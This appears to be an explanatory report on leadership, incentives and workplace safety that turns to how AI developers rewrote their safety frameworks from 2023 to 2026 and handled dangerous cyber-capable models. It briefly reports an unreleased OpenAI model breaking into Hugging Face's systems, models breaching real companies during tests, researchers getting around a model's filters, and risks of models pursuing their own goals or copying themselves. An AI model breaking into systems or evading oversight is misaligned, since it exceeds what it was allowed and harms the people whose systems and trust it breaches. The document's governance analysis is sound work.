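In Claims Journal (2026), other researchers report that firms had about 24 percent fewer workplace injuries if their chief executives had grown up amid severe floods, hurricanes or earthquakes. That is more than twice the reduction that followed inspections in California. The researchers allowed for other differences between the firms and their leaders, and tests suggested that a general dislike of risk did not explain the result. But the chief executives were not assigned to companies at random, and careful companies may prefer to hire careful people.

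*The impact of generalist CEOs on workplace safety* (2025) found that workplaces were safer under chief executives with broad management skills, partly because these executives gave employees lighter workloads. The link was stronger at firms that were short of money or faced intense competition. Good management may matter more when money is scarce, because a poor manager will waste what little there is. That would explain why the link was stronger under pressure, when a structuralist might expect a chief executive to have less room to make a difference. If so, the study is better evidence about leaders' competence than about their conscience.

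### What workers say about safety

Researchers can also survey employees rather than study their managers directly. Safety climate is employees' view of their organisation's safety policies and how it applies them. EHS Journal's *New Research* lists questions about whether managers consider safety when they promote people and set the speed of production, and whether safety staff have the power they need. Many of these questions are about incentives, because workers who see a reckless foreman promoted learn what the company rewards, regardless of its written rules.

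*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and Wallace, 2009) combined earlier studies of people and their surroundings. Workers' knowledge and motivation had the strongest links with how safely they behaved, closely followed by safety climate. Accidents and injuries, however, were most strongly linked to the climate that a whole group of workers shared. This makes sense because a careful welder can still get hurt if the rest of the crew leaves gas valves open.

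A later review, *A meta-analysis of personality and workplace safety* by Beus, Dhanani and McCord, compared the two explanations more directly. It found that safety climate accounted for most of the explained differences in safe behaviour. Personality still made a substantial separate contribution, with agreeable and conscientious workers behaving more safely.

Later reviews, including *How it safety climate formed* (He et al., 2019), treat safety climate as a reliable predictor of accidents, but this doesn't show that improving the climate would prevent them. If a refinery has a fire in March and researchers survey its workers in April, the fire may lead workers to say that managers neglect safety. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne et al., 2010) examined the two directions separately and found that injuries predicted an organisation's safety climate better than its safety climate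 predicted injuries. Something else could also cause both the injuries and the poor climate. A company short of cash might postpone repairs, injuring workers and convincing them that managers don't care.

Unreported injuries make the link between safety climate and injuries harder to measure. Beus, Payne and colleagues cite a government audit suggesting that up to two thirds of American workplace injuries go unreported, partly because workers fear punishment or the loss of a bonus. A company where workers are afraid to report injuries could therefore have a poor safety climate but few recorded injuries. In that case, the true link would be stronger than the studies found.

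### How one chief executive changed Alcoa's incentives

Paul O'Neill became chief executive of Alcoa, an American aluminium company, in 1987. In *The Power of Habit* (2012), the journalist Charles Duhigg writes that O'Neill surprised investors at their first meeting by talking about workers' injuries instead of profits. He said he wanted Alcoa to have no injuries. One investor left and told his clients to sell their shares.

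O'Neill then changed the incentives for Alcoa's managers. Whenever someone got hurt, the head of that business unit had to tell him within 24 hours and present a plan to stop it happening again. To meet the deadline, unit heads needed to hear about injuries quickly from their own managers, who needed to hear from the shop floor. Only people who accepted the system were promoted. In 1996, O'Neill fired a senior executive after learning that the executive had not reported an incident in which fumes made workers ill at a Mexican plant.

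During his time at Alcoa, injuries that made workers miss at least a day of work fell from 1.86 to 0.2 per 100 workers a year. Injury rates also fell across American industry in those years, but much less steeply. Some of Alcoa's decline could have come from workers hiding injuries to please a boss who wanted no injuries, although firing an executive for failing to report would have discouraged that.

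O'Neill's decision supports the individual explanation, because Alcoa's owners and customers had not demanded it and many chief executives in his position would have talked about profits. But wanting to keep their jobs was reason enough for the managers below him to go along, even if they didn't share his convictions. His character shaped their incentives, much as Stonecipher's priorities had shaped incentives at Boeing, with very different results. Alcoa is also famous because O'Neill succeeded, and far fewer people write books about chief executives who announced the same goal and failed.

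### When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive

O'Neill had his board's support, whereas OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, came into conflict with his. The company was controlled by a non-profit whose directors had a legal duty to its mission of benefiting humanity and no duty to maximise investors' returns. On 17 November 2023 they dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them.

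The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they couldn't make employees stay. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on its board, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, including Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted for the dismissal. Within five days, the company agreed to bring Altman back, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

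Employees had a financial reason to want Altman back. OpenAI was arranging for them to sell some of their shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and his dismissal put the sale in doubt. Many staff may also have admired Altman, feared that the company would collapse or felt pressure to sign because their colleagues had. The board made these reactions more likely by explaining very little, and it might have kept more of the staff on its side if it had set out its evidence.

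The episode is weaker evidence about safety than people often assume. A law firm that reviewed it for OpenAI's new board concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted because they no longer trusted Altman, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Former director Helen Toner later said Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Nobody was trying to enforce a particular safety rule, but the staff and Microsoft could have used the same threats against a board that was trying to enforce one.

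AI companies have since used several legal structures. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI's non-profit still controls the business after a reorganisation in October 2025, and owns shares in it that were worth about $130 billion. The non-profit, which is meant to put the mission ahead of profit, would therefore lose a lot of money if a safety decision hurt the share price, although that money would have gone to charitable work.

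A trust whose five members have no financial stake in Anthropic has the power to choose a majority of the company's directors. This removes one conflict of interest, but a large enough majority of shareholders can change the arrangement. The trust also can't stop staff from leaving. xAI dropped its legal commitment to benefit society in May 2024.

### A right to warn

In May 2024, journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left because he doubted that OpenAI would act responsibly, refused to sign even though he believed that refusing would cost him most of his family's wealth. OpenAI then dropped the condition and said it had never taken shares from anyone for refusing to sign.

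Kokotajlo was one of 13 current and former AI company employees who published an open letter in June 2024, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, while many of the dangers they worried about were legal. They asked companies to:

- stop using agreements that prevent criticism of the companies' risks
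- let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- support a culture of open criticism
- not punish employees who go public after other channels have failed.

All four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously. California's SB 53 has since given some staff the right to report catastrophic dangers or violations of the law to the authorities. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel and to send monthly updates to people who use it.

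Company policies have improved too, at least on paper. For its Summer 2026 *AI Safety Index*, the Future of Life Institute rated whistleblowing policies on 29 points, using published documents and companies' answers to a survey. The table shows the results out of 10 for the four highest-scoring companies.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ways to report a concern | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
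| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| Standards for investigations | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Checks that the system works | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Provisions specific to AI safety | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| Overall | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 |

The other five companies scored 1.0 or less. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a full policy. The Institute gave no points where it had no information, so some low-scoring companies may have safeguards they did not disclose.

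The companies did best on measures they can put in writing, such as a hotline or a ban on retaliation, and worst on finding out whether staff use the hotline and what happens to those who do. None had a policy of checking for retaliation in the year after an investigation ended, and none had an outside body certify its system.

A company with a good policy can still be hostile to its critics. Meta scored reasonably well, but it has enforced an agreement that bars a former director, Sarah Wynn-Williams, from criticising the company, with a $50,000 penalty for each breach. In a disputed case, a former Google DeepMind engineer says the company dismissed him for protesting against its military work, while Google denies that it fired him for his opinions.

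### Who speaks and who stays silent

Insiders know things that outsiders can't find out, but those who speak publicly are an unusual group. People who think their company is reckless are more likely to resign, and those who resign are freer to talk. Thirteen signatures could come from a workforce in which almost everybody or almost nobody was worried. The letter supporting Altman had the opposite problem, because refusing to sign was conspicuous when nearly everyone else had signed.

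Owning shares can also affect what people say. An employee whose savings are mostly in company stock loses money if a warning delays a product. If she leaves but keeps her shares, she still has a conflict of interest, and she may gain another by joining a competitor. Testimony that costs the speaker money, like Kokotajlo's, is therefore stronger evidence of sincerity than praise from someone who profits by it, though a sincere speaker can still be wrong about the danger.

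An anonymous survey of all staff would help because it would include people who would never sign a letter. Boeing's survey showed how common undue pressure was, which outsiders could hardly have learned from a few whistleblowers. The Future of Life Institute defines good practice as a survey in which at least 70 percent of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. Its 2026 index lists no such survey for any of the nine companies it covers.

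Even an anonymous survey would not remove the influence of employees' shares on their answers. Barends and colleagues found that people are much more likely to behave unethically when they can justify it to themselves. Employees who stand to become rich if their company moves quickly have a strong incentive to believe that moving quickly is safe, and they may sincerely say that it is.

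## How AI developers rewrote their safety rules, 2023 to 2026

AI companies rarely publish staff surveys, but they do publish their safety frameworks, so anyone can compare successive versions. Zhu counted how many commitments companies loosened, but it also matters which commitments changed and when. The frameworks are weaker evidence of motives, because a company that loosens a rule will usually give a respectable reason, whether or not it is the real one. They also don't record what staff did when a model came close to a threshold.

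The table covers the first three companies to publish frameworks. A competitor clause lets a company relax its safeguards if a rival offers a similar product with weaker ones.

| Version | When a model crosses a threshold | Competitor clause | Who decides | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Pause until the matching safeguards are ready | Only for an extreme emergency | Executives, overseen by the board | No standing requirement |
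| Anthropic, October 2024 | Same | Yes, if a rival passes a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy | Outside experts give advice |
| Anthropic, February 2026 onwards | Publish an analysis of the risk; delay only in certain competitive situations | Reversed: Anthropic must match careful rivals | Same two people, plus the board and trust if the case relies heavily on rivals' risks | Compulsory for a heavily redacted report on a "highly capable" model |
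| OpenAI, December 2023 | No release at High and no further development at Critical, unless safeguards lower the risk | None | Leadership, advised by a safety group; the board can overrule it | Independent audits, at intervals OpenAI sets |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical | Yes, with conditions | Same | At OpenAI's discretion |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | No general release until an internal body accepts the safety case | Following the framework may depend on rivals doing the same | Internal governance bodies | None required |
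| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Same, extended to some large internal uses | Removed | Same | None required |

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. The company promised to pause if a model became capable enough to need the next level's safeguards before they were ready. Rivals' actions could justify an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly enough to threaten imminent catastrophe.

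Anthropic has since explained how it expected the promise to work. Its teams would have to finish safeguards before launching a model, so they could not keep putting the work off. Rivals would copy the policy. When a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would help persuade governments and other companies to act too.

The October 2024 version kept the promise to pause but widened the exception, so that the promise depended partly on what other companies did. If a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, on the grounds that it would then add little to the danger. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the US government to regulate.

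According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company also used that version to add a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research and to downgrade an existing one. A model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help now led to more testing and faster preparation, but no longer triggered stricter safeguards automatically.

In October 2024, Anthropic doubled the interval between full evaluations from three months to six. It had recently missed the three-month deadline by three days, and it said the longer interval would prevent rushed testing. That may well be true, since testers who spend all their time producing quarterly results have little left for improving the tests. But to an outsider counting missed deadlines, compliance would have seemed to improve even if Anthropic tested its models no faster.

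Anthropic's two revisions in 2025 were smaller. In March, it added a threshold for help with state weapons programmes and dropped a commitment to write the tests for each safety level before it built models at the level below. In May, it removed all sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves that its ASL-3 security had to stop. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state.

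Anthropic put ASL-3 into effect that same month. It gave a reasonable explanation for the narrower list, saying that the biological threat came mainly from large numbers of users tricking a model into helping them, and that only a few employees could have stolen the model anyway. But a company that realized it could not meet the original standard in time would have had an equally good reason to make the change, and the text is consistent with both explanations.

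### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite. Anthropic gave three reasons for it.

Anthropic found the thresholds much vaguer than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out. The results were ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such a study ends. Anthropic says it applied the stricter safeguards in doubtful cases, but its own uncertainty made it hard to persuade anyone else.

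Governments had also moved slowly, in what Anthropic calls "an anti-regulatory political climate". A single company might be unable to achieve the safeguards needed for future models. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, a research organisation, which concluded that protecting models from theft by the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

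Anthropic could have kept its promise on paper by defining the higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet. It says it rejected this because it would have undermined the policy's purpose. The point about impossible safeguards is a less convincing reason for change. Anthropic says it recognised from the start that it probably couldn't provide some of the later safeguards alone, and that it had hoped governments would be helping by then. Between 2023 and 2026 it mostly learned that this help hadn't come, which is the situation where a promise to pause matters most.

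The new policy therefore rests on a different argument, which Anthropic calls a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Gan's model gives this some support, because one developer's restraint achieved only about a quarter of the reduction that a common rule would. But a quarter is still substantial, and Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen". The 2024 clause allowed Anthropic to relax only if a rival was at or near a threshold without equivalent safeguards, whereas in 2026 Anthropic removed the pause in anticipation of such a situation.

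Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, published an account on the day the new version was released. He described pressure under the old policy to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities. Such pressure can influence even honest scientists. When test results are ambiguous, a scientist who knows that one answer will halt her colleagues' work may ask for more evidence before giving it.

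Anthropic's statements from the time fit his account. Two weeks before the rewrite, the company concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and took judgments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, which was some of the work it would have had to do if the model had crossed the threshold.

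Karnofsky was defending his own revision, but his admission that a safety rule was distorting Anthropic's judgment was unflattering to the company. His account also suggests that Anthropic could have let an outside body decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. Instead, the company removed most of the consequence of crossing one. In Gujarat, where factories had a reason to want lenient audits, researchers took away their power to choose the auditor and left the pollution limits unchanged.

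### What replaced it

Anthropic's own commitments are nearly the same as its recommendations for the industry for models that could help someone with basic scientific training make a known type of chemical or biological weapon. They differ more for models that could automate AI research. For these models, Anthropic recommends that every developer show that it could resist even well-funded attackers and that no employee, including the chief executive, could misuse a model to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan is to run ambitious security projects, keep and analyse records of all its critical development work, and publish the results. It says it "cannot commit" to following the recommendations unilaterally.

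One of the policy's two new instruments is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of public goals that Anthropic grades itself on and does not treat as hard commitments. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic set out to build an internal system that could find ways around its biological-weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its bounty programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company had only "moderate confidence" of finishing by January 2027, but it finished in October 2026.

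That goal was demanding and had a clear test. Others were easier, such as launching some unconventional security research projects, which Anthropic had done by April. The company has to explain any goal it misses, but nobody can make it stop work until it meets the goal.

The other instrument is a Risk Report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. It has to cover all released models and the most worrying unreleased ones, estimate the risk that remains after safeguards, and explain why the benefits justify it. If Anthropic argues that its models add little risk because rivals' models are already dangerous, it must compare itself with those rivals and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy must approve the report, and when that argument plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the company's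 independent trust must also agree.

These rules ask Anthropic for more information than the old policy did. The commitments to delay are much narrower, and they apply to models that can automate AI research:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control. This ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
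- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, it will delay until its own are at least as good.

Neither commitment covers a close race in which at least one rival is careless or secretive. The race models predict the most danger in this situation, which is probably also the most likely one. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, which leaves the decision to the people in charge at the time.

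### Moving the threshold for AI research

Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July 2026, and on 2 December it still listed the last revision, version 3.4, as current. Some of the changes made the rules stricter. The trust can now demand an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers, and Anthropic must say so if it removes material from a public report. Another change loosened the rules. The complete reports used to go to all staff with ordinary clearance, but now Anthropic must show them to a minimum of 200 employees. Anthropic says some information had become too sensitive to share more widely in a growing company.

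Anthropic had the most trouble with the threshold for automating AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost. The company can also cross it if two years' worth of AI progress happens in one, probably because AI is doing the research. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective computing power, a year at double speed would bring an 81-fold gain.

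Version 3.0 did not make clear whether the threshold meant doubling researchers' productivity or doubling the speed of AI progress itself, and version 3.1 specified progress. Version 3.4 addressed the case where progress would have halved in speed because other improvements were running out, but AI tools doubled it back to its earlier speed. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway acceleration.

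On 10 November 2026, four months after that revision, Anthropic announced that it had crossed the threshold. This is some evidence against the sceptical view that the company was moving the threshold as it approached it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the announcement, which appeared in a filing for the company's planned sale of shares. Anthropic based its decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A day earlier, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not cross the threshold by itself, though it was uncertain about this.

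This fits Karnofsky's account, since Anthropic became more willing to declare a dangerous capability once doing so no longer threatened to stop its work. There are other explanations. AI progress may have become fast enough to leave little doubt about the capability. A company that misleads investors in a share filing can also face lawsuits, and some investors may have welcomed news that Anthropic's research was speeding up.

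The declaration committed Anthropic to much less than it would have under the old rules. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards. That version had a similar threshold for a dramatic acceleration in research, and crossing it required stricter safeguards. Under the current version, the main automatic consequence is an outside review, and it applies only if Anthropic redacts so much of the public Risk Report that readers can't judge its conclusions.

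### Did Anthropic break its promise?

In October 2026, Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, included version 3.0 in a list of Anthropic's failings because it "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when the company can't give enough assurance about risk. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints the list and a long public reply from Amodei, the chief executive.

According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei conceded that Anthropic had handled some of the other items badly but defended the new policy as necessary for flexibility. He also listed safety decisions that had cost the company money, including its support for SB 53 and its strict filters on biological questions. Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions were costly but suspects that the company had other pressing reasons for several of them.

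Anthropic did not technically break its rule. It changed the rule before any model had triggered a pause, and it had always said it would revise the policy. But people who took a job or bought a product because of the promise had no say in the change. They had relied on Anthropic to keep the promise when doing so became difficult, and the company withdrew it as that moment approached, which fits the pattern of time inconsistency.

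Williams and Freund, of the research centre GovAI, had mixed views of Anthropic's revision, even though they prefer honesty to a promise that a company won't keep. If the developers that modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's also copy the revision, the loss will extend beyond one company's promise.

Anthropic has since promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve future models. Amodei calls this an experiment in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, where he argues that the industry must slow down and proposes laws to limit the speed of AI development. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the wait hopelessly inadequate. He calculates that it would add at most 84 days if six more generations of models separate the start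 of runaway improvement from an extremely dangerous AI, an assumption he considers optimistic.

The waiting period does have one advantage over the old promise. It applies whether or not anyone has judged a model dangerous, so ambiguous test results can't delay it. It is also a small enough burden that Anthropic might keep to it.

Amodei writes in the same essay that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This promise has the weakness that Karnofsky described, because it depends on what the company's leaders believe, and they would have strong reasons to avoid that conclusion. Anthropic is also working on a public policy proposal about the pace of AI development, due by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

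### OpenAI rewrites its framework twice

OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023. According to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, OpenAI set up its Safety Advisory Group and restricted models according to their risk. OpenAI would not release a model whose risk was still High after safeguards, and would stop developing one whose risk was still Critical.

The second version, released in April 2025, changed which risks OpenAI tracked. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most" and stronger requirements for reducing them. It stopped tracking persuasion. The 2023 framework had treated persuasion as its own category and rated a model Critical if it could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm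 and that it would deal with it elsewhere. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz agreed that society as a whole has to respond to many of the dangers of persuasion, but did not think this excused OpenAI from watching for them.

Outside critics disagreed about whether the rewrite was a retreat. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* judged the new version clearly better organised. It also praised OpenAI for covering the danger that a model might pursue its own goals while staff were using it inside the company, a danger the old version had covered in one sentence. But the reviewer concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI did not say how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked.

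This version also introduced OpenAI's competitor clause, which lets the company lower its safeguards if it can confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are stronger.

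These conditions, especially the last one, are stricter than those in Anthropic's 2024 clause. If a rival's filters stopped 80 percent of dangerous requests and OpenAI's stopped 99 percent, OpenAI could not weaken its filters to the rival's level. It could still weaken them considerably, and OpenAI itself would decide whether the added risk was meaningful.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework again. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reports that one of the company's unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and that Astra had shown signs of reaching the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. It cites both as evidence of growing risks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that most of the framework dated from 2023, when such capabilities were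 still hypothetical. OpenAI told reporters that the new measures were part of a broader tightening, not only a reaction to the breach.

As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published the new text, and it has continued to use the old one. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the first model the company had rated Critical. The rating meant that, with the right tools, Astra could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person directing each step.

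OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, is the best clue to what the new framework will require. The company argues that developers should have to document their safety reasoning before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those that nuclear and aviation companies prepare. OpenAI says it is "working on a framework to codify these practices".

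If OpenAI does require safety cases before training, staff would have to justify the training itself, not just the release. That would matter because the Hugging Face break-in involved a model that OpenAI had not released. But the company calls full safety cases an aspiration, and it hasn't said who would have to accept one before training went ahead.

OpenAI has changed its safety practices since April 2025 without changing its written framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20 percent, which is a lot for a company short of computing power. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a series of protections that begins with isolating models during research, long before release.

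OpenAI and Anthropic both rewrote their rules as models approached the highest thresholds. A company might do this to escape a rule that is about to constrain it, or because a rule written for hypothetical models turns out to be wrong in its details once those models exist. Anthropic's rewrite removed a burdensome obligation, while OpenAI's may add one, judging by what the company has said so far.

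### Google DeepMind removes a condition

Google DeepMind went in the opposite direction from Anthropic. It published its first framework in May 2024. In the second version, published in February 2025, the company added that it might not follow its own rules unless other developers adopted similar ones. This condition was broader than OpenAI's clause because it applied to the whole framework and didn't require Google DeepMind to prove anything about a rival. The company removed the condition in September 2025.

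The same version added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale, five months after OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion. Google DeepMind still says that protecting society depends on other companies too, but its rules no longer permit it to do less for that reason.

Google gave up an exemption it already had, which it would have had little reason to do if competition pushed steadily towards weaker rules. It may have thought that the exemption looked bad, or that it would never need it. Removing it also did no immediate harm to Google, whereas keeping to the framework when a rival doesn't could set the company back a great deal. Even so, companies facing similar competition made different choices within a few months of each other, so competition alone does not determine what they write.

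### When comparing yourself with rivals raises the total risk

Competitor clauses are based on the idea of marginal risk. If a dangerous product is already on the market, a second one may add little danger, and strict safeguards on the second may only drive customers to the first. GovAI argued in October 2025 that companies that reason this way can still raise the total risk.

One difficulty is that a company can't fully verify whether a rival's weaker safeguards justify lowering its own. It needs to know that the rival's model is as dangerous as its own, that the rival's safeguards are in fact weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would add little harm. It can test a rival's public model, but it can't see how the rival monitors its users or protects the model from theft. It also has a commercial reason to conclude that lowering its safeguards is justified.

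The number of users matters too. Suppose, with invented figures, that one user in ten million would try to make a biological weapon with an AI model's help. A rival with 10 million users and no safeguards gives one such person access. If a company with 500 million users then drops its safeguards, it gives access to 50 more. A determined attacker among those 50 who follows AI news might have switched to the rival's model anyway, but someone who would only act on help from the chatbot already on his phone would not.

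Small increases in risk can also add up. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1 percent a year, and companies take turns relaxing a safeguard, each time raising the risk by a tenth of its current level. After ten such steps, the risk is 2.6 percent, though every company can truthfully say that it made things only slightly worse. NASA came to accept damage to the space shuttle through a similar series of small steps.

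A fixed baseline prevents this drift. OpenAI's High threshold for biological weapons uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline, and Anthropic measures help with novel weapons against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. But when OpenAI then decides how strong its safeguards must be, its competitor clause introduces a moving baseline.

The argument from marginal risk is more persuasive against long pauses than against filters for biological weapons. A developer that pauses for a long time falls behind its rivals, and the public may gain little if careless rivals carry on. But a rival's carelessness is a poor excuse for switching off the filters, because Anthropic found that it could run its ASL-3 protections "at reasonable costs" even if its rivals did not. Anthropic's current policy roughly follows this distinction. It promises to keep those protections whatever other developers do,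 and makes only its delays depend on what they do. OpenAI's clause would let it weaken its filters as well.

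## What AI developers did when models became more dangerous in 2026

Safety frameworks leave many decisions to the people in charge, so how a company acts when its models become dangerous is separate evidence of how it responds to higher stakes. The most urgent danger in 2026 was to computer security. AI models became good enough at finding software flaws to help criminals or spies break into well-protected systems, and some models broke into real companies' systems during tests.

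### Anthropic holds back Claude Mythos

In early April, Anthropic had a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find security flaws better than all but the most skilled people. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anyone else with the model could have found the same flaws and used them before the software's owners fixed them.

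On 7 April, Anthropic offered its Mythos model only to people who would use it for defence. It could instead have kept the model for its own staff or released it to everyone with filters it had not yet tried. Eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software got access. Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million of free use. It planned to test new filters on a less dangerous model before offering anything as capable as Mythos to the public.

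Some doubted that caution was Anthropic's real reason for restricting access to Mythos. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing", as Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports. TPI Media Group pointed out that awe at Anthropic's technology would make the company more attractive to investors if it went public. But on 7 May, days after Altman's criticism, OpenAI also limited access to a cybersecurity model of its own, offering it to a small group of vetted security teams, according to Machine Herald (2026).

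That spring, Anthropic also did expensive safety work that brought it little publicity at the time. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published at the end of August, describes how the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. It also froze changes to its training environments for roughly a month, after finding that it was producing them faster than it could check them. This is Anthropic's own account and it followed some embarrassing incidents, but a company that wanted only attention would have had little reason to do the work.

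Anthropic may also have restricted access to Mythos because it lacked the computing power to offer such a large model to everyone. Analytics Insight's *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns* concluded that such limits may have slowed the company but that safety concerns were shaping the final decision. If a chip shortage had been the only problem, Anthropic could have raised the price until demand matched supply, instead of giving free access to organisations it chose for their role in security. A shortage would still have reduced the revenue Anthropic gave up by being cautious, because it could not have served all those customers anyway.

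The restricted release could still bring in revenue. Once the free credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that they sent to Mythos and $125 per million that it produced. That is four to five times what OpenAI charged in June for its best model, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). Even at those prices, a few dozen customers would probably have brought in less than a general release.

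Estimates of what Anthropic gave up by restricting the model's release vary widely. *Against credulous AI hype* quotes the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who thought a general release would probably push Anthropic's yearly revenue into the hundreds of billions of dollars. The essay objects that he gave no source and that Anthropic might have been promoting a model that wasn't ready to sell. The public waited nine weeks for a model of the same class. Caution was probably a real reason for the restriction, but Anthropic did not have to give up much for long.

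### The government takes Fable 5 offline

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use. It had the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, but much stronger filters. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that the filters passed risky requests about hacking, biology or chemistry to a weaker model. Anthropic deliberately set the filters to catch many harmless requests as well.

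In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus mocked Anthropic for selling in June a model it had called too dangerous in April. The company had said in April that it wanted to release such models once it had better safeguards, and it had since doubled its safeguards staff. But it also had a financial reason to hurry. The launch came just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed to go public, according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026).

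Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The order relied on export controls, which limit what foreigners may obtain from American companies. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon without details of the security concern. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality right away, so it withdrew both models worldwide.

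The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable's filters. Anthropic argued that this added little risk beyond what other models already posed. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models could find the same software flaws without any workaround. Anthropic also warned that if the government applied the same standard to everyone, it would essentially stop all new releases by leading developers.

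*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. But Anthropic had strong reasons to settle, because it had federal contracts and was preparing to sell shares. Few investors would want to buy shares in a company whose best product the government might switch off again.

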